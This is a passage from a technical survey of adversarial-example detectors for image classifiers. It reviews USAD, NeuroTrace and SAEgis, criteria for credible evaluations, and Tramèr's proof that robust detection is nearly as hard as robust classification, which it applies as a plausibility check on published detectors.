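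$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \ell\left(\phi(z_i), \phi(z_j)\right),$$

where $\ell$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. The statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the group and that of the reference set. The other statistic measures sensitivity to noise. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to each image several times, record how its features vary together, and compare these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both statistics, taking into account how they vary on clean data.

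A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the group being tested with the reference set, splits the pool at random many times, and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values. If the group is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the original split is no different from a random one, so its statistic exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. A harmless change in the source, such as a new camera, could also set off the alarm.

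On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every group of ten PGD images at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while an earlier test based on MMD flagged 29%. USAD was weaker on fainter changes, flagging only 22% of groups of 50 PGD images on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a white-box adaptive attack, which raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic for the whole group. The table gives the share of fully adversarial groups that each test still flagged when the attack targeted that test.

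| Images in group | Spread alone | Noise response alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 39% | 82% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% | 100% |

Larger groups help because small differences that evade detection in one image add up across the group. But USAD's advantage over its parts is suspiciously large, since an attack that suppressed both statistics would leave it little to detect. The attack's objective has no adjustable weight between fooling the classifier and evading the test, although Metzen's experiments showed how much that weight matters. The iterative attacks also took only five steps. A longer attack, tried with several weights, would be a better test.

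USAD works best against bursts of attacks. When ten images in a group of 50 were adversarial, it flagged 35% of groups, while the spread statistic alone flagged 78%. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, groups of 50 would give 2,000 tests and about 100 false alarms. USAD would probably flag both affected groups if the attacks arrived together and filled them, but if they arrived at random, most affected groups would contain a single attack, which the test would almost certainly miss. After a correct alarm, the operator still has to find the adversarial inputs within the group.

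### Many known attacks or an unseen one

The NeuroTrace detector trained on all six attacks got near-perfect results, but the test included only attacks it was trained on. The results therefore don't show whether it learned something the attacks share or six separate patterns. Ben Hmida and Khan rightly decline to call this detector "attack-agnostic", though their table labels these rows "Transfer".

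Only one of their experiments measures generalisation to unseen attacks. It trains on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tests on the others, or the reverse. The experiment appears to use 30 clean test images. In that case, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.3%, so the true-positive rates reported at a 1% false-positive rate are rates at zero false alarms.

Differences in training data affect the comparison between NeuroTrace and CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector. NeuroTrace scores 99.75% against PGD, and CIGA scores 90.09%. NeuroTrace's figure matches the result for the version trained on all six attacks, while CIGA learns only from benign inputs. When NeuroTrace was trained only on attacks that don't use gradients, its accuracy against PGD was 96.67%.

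SAEgis shows how much detection can drop on an unseen attack. On one set of photographs, a single-layer version caught 95% of images altered by M-Attack when Wang and colleagues selected the attack-related units using M-Attack itself, but 35% when they used an older attack. Combining three layers raised detection from 35% to 99%. However, they had chosen those layers using one of the attack and dataset pairs they later tested, so this result may be somewhat optimistic.

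### What a credible report contains

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers use strong attacks, show that white-box attacks fail, test on more than MNIST, and report true-positive and false-positive rates. Most of the papers they examined did not do these things, which they admit may seem obvious. Together with later results, their advice suggests six things to look for:

- The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, preferably with the full curve.
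- An attack aimed at this particular detector, using the score on which it bases its decision.
- Attacks that the detector did not see in training.
- More than one distance, since a detector trained for L-infinity changes may miss L2 changes.
- More than one dataset, since a detector may rely on a quirk such as MNIST's black borders.
- The attack's own success rate, since a detector may look good only because the attack was weak.

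Readers can also use the success rate to calculate how often an attack defeats the whole system. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks reached their target class at least 96.4% of the time, and 57.2% of the successful PGD images on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier. PGD attempts on CIFAR-10 therefore defeated the whole system at least 55% of the time.

The table compares four papers from 2026.

| | Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Wan and Yang | Zhou and colleagues | Ben Hmida and Khan |
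|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 1% false positives or lower | Yes | Yes, below 0.1% | No, 5% per group | Yes |
| Attack aimed at the detector | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attacks not used in training | Yes | Yes, but similar ones | Yes, it trains on none | Yes, in one experiment |
| More than one distance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| More than one dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack success rate | At least 96.4% | Number of successes | Tests only successful attacks | No |

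Vashagh and Razavi-Far's paper is the only one of the four that meets all six conditions, and it reports by far the lowest detection rates. Its verifier faced much harder attacks than VoteAlign or NeuroTrace did, so it may well be no worse than the other detectors.

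## What a robust detector would imply about robust classification

Readers can check a detection result without running an attack by comparing it with existing robust classifiers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to run, but it would need no further training. If a detector's results imply a classifier much better than any that exists, then either the detector is a breakthrough in classification or the attack used to test it was too weak.

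### Two kinds of robust risk

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system, $f_{det}$, which gives each input either a label or the rejection symbol $\bot$. The system's ordinary risk, $R(f_{det})$, is the share of clean inputs that it mislabels or rejects.

For a classifier $f_{clf}$ that can't reject anything, the robust risk is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget produces a wrong label:

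$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(f_{clf}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f_{clf}(\hat x)\ne y\}\right].$$

Here $d$ is the distance, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For a system that can reject, the robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv\text{-}det}(f_{det}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f_{det}(x)\ne y \ \text{ or } \ f_{det}(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right].$$

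The system succeeds on a photograph of a truck only if it labels the clean photograph "truck" and either gives every altered version that label or rejects it. A detector that rejects everything fails because it rejects the clean photograph. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus the risk of failure.

### Building the classifier

Suppose the classifier receives an image $\hat x$, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$. It then takes these steps:

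1. Run the detector system on $\hat x$. If the system gives a label, output that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat x$, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, assume that the system is robust on $x$ at distance ε. It then accepts the clean image, which lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$, so the search always has at least one image to find and the third step never happens. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead. By the triangle inequality,

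$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $x'$ is still close enough to $x$ for the system's robustness to apply. Any image that the system accepts within that distance has the label $y$, and the classifier's answer is correct.

For example, if a detector is robust at 8/255, the attacker can change each colour value by up to four levels and the search can change it by up to four more, for a total of at most eight.

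The classifier is correct under perturbations of size up to ε/2 on every image where the detector system is robust up to ε, so its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the system's at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is also no lower, because it gives the same label as the system whenever the system gives one.

The same geometry appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid words are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result mixes 0s and 1s. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid word, such as 000 for 010. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to the valid words, and the search corresponds to choosing the nearest one.

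An ordinary image classifier is a very poor code in this sense, because it accepts almost anything as a valid word. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Almost any picture therefore lies close to images that the network confidently classifies as trucks. A robust detector would have to reject nearly all of those images while accepting real trucks.

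### From classifier to detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within ε/2 of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

Suppose the classifier is robust on $x$ at ε/2, but an altered image $\hat x$ within ε of $x$ gets past the detector with a wrong label. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this midpoint the correct label because it is robust on $x$, and the wrong label because the detector accepted $\hat x$. These contradict, so no such image exists. Tramèr states the result for any distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which exists under the L2 and L-infinity distances.

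The converse has a drawback, because the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a class boundary. If the classifier has 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, the detector labels only 79% of clean images correctly, and users would notice that it rejects or mislabels the other 21%.

Neither construction retrains the model, so neither needs more data. Any limit on how robust a classifier can become with a given amount of data therefore also applies to detectors, at twice the distance. The paper gives half the distance in one such example, but the theorem supports only twice the distance. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses the same reasoning to argue that it is also hard to robustly detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Results about computing time don't carry over, because both constructions may take impractically long to run.

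### Using the theorem as a plausibility check

Tramèr asks readers to compare two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier achieves 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second is that a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier in 2021 that used no outside photographs reached about 79% at 4/255. The second claim implies the first, even though it might have seemed reasonable.

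Most papers on detectors don't report robust risk with detection. If they give error rates at a fixed threshold, a reader can bound it:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv\text{-}det}(f_{det}) \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R(f_{det}).$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, and the last term is the error rate on clean images. The sum may count an image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it, so the paper's results may imply more robustness than the bound shows. An AUROC alone isn't enough to calculate the bound.

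Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 and tested it with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 95% accurate, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks within an L2 distance of 4 while flagging at most 20% of clean images. The robust accuracy with detection would be at least

$$100 - 5 - 19 - 20 = 56\%.$$

This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The attack was adaptive but almost certainly too weak. The MNIST result was even stranger. The reported rates implied a robust accuracy of at least 74% at distance 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could have replaced a 3 with an 8.

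Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the state of the art, and the table lists some of these. The two exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Test set | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
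| Ma | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Xu | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which overstates a few. The gap was four points for Grosse's scheme, seven for Feinman's, and two for a detector by Yu and colleagues.

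Many of the designers tested only static attacks, and they could also object that Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case robustness, which they never claimed. But an operator who relies on the published figures against a real attacker makes the same assumption. By 2020, adaptive attacks had defeated or badly weakened at least five of the schemes in the table, and this check would have given readers reason to expect that. Tramèr compares the situation to one of Scott Aaronson's signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong: the method would also yield a much stronger result that the paper never discusses.

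### Checking two recent detectors

On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier flagged 5.6% of clean images and let through 57.2% of successful PGD attacks at 8/255. The classifier it protects mislabelled 7.0% of clean images. The bound gives

$$100 - 5.6 - 57.2 - 7.0 = 30.2\%.$$

The attacks used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the 57.2% applies to 93% of the test set. Counting this way raises the figure to about 34%.

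The theorem requires a comparison with the best classifier at 4/255, but RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. In April 2026, its top model had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. That model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these numbers, since a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. (Bunzel lists 75.28%, but that figure is for another model, and a stronger attack has since reduced it to 73.10%.) As Salvatore and colleagues point out, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack.

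The verifier's 30% to 34% is far below this range, so it passes the check. Even a classifier trained with single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute, reached about 62% at 4/255 in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025).

For a classifier that never rejects an input, robust accuracy with detection equals robust accuracy, so the verifier can also be compared with such classifiers directly, without the theorem. This comparison is more demanding. At the full 8/255, the top model on RobustBench scores 73.71%, more than twice the verifier's score, and is slightly more accurate on clean images than the verifier's classifier. However, it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. A ResNet-18, the kind of network that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used, is a fairer comparison. RobustBench lists one trained without extra images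 that scores 52.48% under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 85.71%. The verifier seems to trade robustness for accuracy on clean images.

RADAR does much worse on the check. Against the fine-tuned detector, the adaptive attack succeeded on about 1% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, and the detector's false-positive rate was 5%. Even if the classifier mislabelled 10% of clean images, the robust accuracy with detection would be at least 84%. That implies a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at 8/255, ten points above the best on RobustBench. A weak test is a more likely explanation than such a breakthrough, because Lapid and colleagues used a large step size in their attack.

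Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works, because the check catches an inflated result only if it exceeds the state of the art in robust classification. Yin's generative system had 55% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 in its original test. This was well below the 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255, so it passed the check, but a better attack reduced its accuracy to 37%.

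### Detectors with a proof

A certified defence has a mathematical proof covering every change within the budget, so no future attack can lower its certified accuracy. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

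These numbers fit the factor of two closely, and they can't be the result of weak attacks. But the theorem predicts less here than it might seem to, because a slow certified classifier that beat the state of the art wouldn't be very surprising. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. Sheikholeslami's detector also runs efficiently, unlike the one in the converse theorem. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later gave the network several rejection classes instead of one. They had to add a training penalty to make the network use them all, and they report a better balance between clean and certified accuracy.

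A certified detector can catch every attack if its users accept enough false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes. An adversarial image lies within ε of a clean image with a different label, so its top score can't lead by much, and the method rejects every image with such a narrow lead. On a network whose Lipschitz constant is known exactly, this provably catches all successful L2 attacks within ε, but in one test it also flagged 31.5% of clean inputs. Robust accuracy with detection in that test therefore can't exceed 68.5%, despite a true-positive rate of 100%.

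### How much the slow classifier matters

The check depends on the belief that a slow robust classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. If robust classification were easy with unlimited computing time, a detector that implied a slow robust classifier would not be surprising.

Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether more computing time would make robust classification easier, but gives some evidence that time isn't the main obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one artificial task, better robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so their difficulty is generalising to new ones. The slow classifier built from a robust detector also uses its extra time only when classifying an input, not during training.

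The recent top five models on RobustBench complicate this argument. All five relied on at least 50 million synthetic images, which supports the view that data matters. But generative models produced those images, so computing power has partly substituted for new photographs.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is provably more robust than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The task is artificial and generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true for image classifiers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some tasks of this kind, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder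 than using extra time to correct the model's answers.

A faster version of Tramèr's classifier might be possible in practice. Its search needs to find only one accepted image, and attackers already use gradients to look for such images. But a gradient search is not guaranteed to find one, and Tramèr considers an efficient general construction implausible.

The proof also requires a true distance, which excludes adversarial patches because their usual measure of size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A patch changes one block of neighbouring pixels, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of pixels in the block. A small patch in the top left corner followed by another in the bottom right changes two separate blocks, so the two don't form a single larger patch. The detector's robustness therefore doesn't cover the attacker's change combined with the search's change.

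### What rejection can still gain

Rebuffi and colleagues' classifiers, the source of the 79% at 4/255, reach at most 64.58% at 8/255 on RobustBench when trained without outside photographs. By the converse theorem, a slow detector built from the 79% classifier would still reach 79% at double the distance, 8/255. Being allowed to reject inputs would therefore add about 14 points.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this measure never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. In a self-driving car, for example, rejecting an image of a speed-limit sign may require a person to step in. They tested CCAT, a classifier that rejects images when its confidence is low, on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4. Its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%, but for 99.3% of the test images, an attacker could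 trigger a rejection with a change of 0.02 or less.

They therefore require the system to label an image correctly after any change up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, and allow rejection only beyond that. Starting from a classifier $f^*$, their system rejects every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of a class boundary. For tasks with two classes, they proved that its robust risk at ε under this stricter rule is no higher than the ordinary robust risk of $f^*$ at

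$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\delta$ to one half gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse theorem. They also showed that no better general bound is possible.

Chen and colleagues then built a usable version that replaces the exhaustive search with ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, it rejects an image if PGD can change its label with a perturbation of at most about 1.4/255. For a budget of 8/255, the converse theorem would use a radius of 4/255, but they chose a smaller one so that the system rejects only about 5% of correctly classified clean images. At that radius, even with an exact search, the formula would guarantee only the base classifier's robustness at about 6.6/255, so most of the factor of two is lost.

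Under adaptive attacks at 8/255, the system had 57.1% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of base classifier when it rejected low-confidence images instead. The improvement is modest, which makes it easier to believe. However, PGD can miss a nearby change of label, and each image takes ten extra gradient steps.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender trains the model after receiving the unlabelled test images, including any that an attacker has altered. The paper reports 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cites. Tramèr's theorem concerns a fixed model, so it doesn't directly limit this approach. However, a live service would have to retrain the model for each new batch of images.
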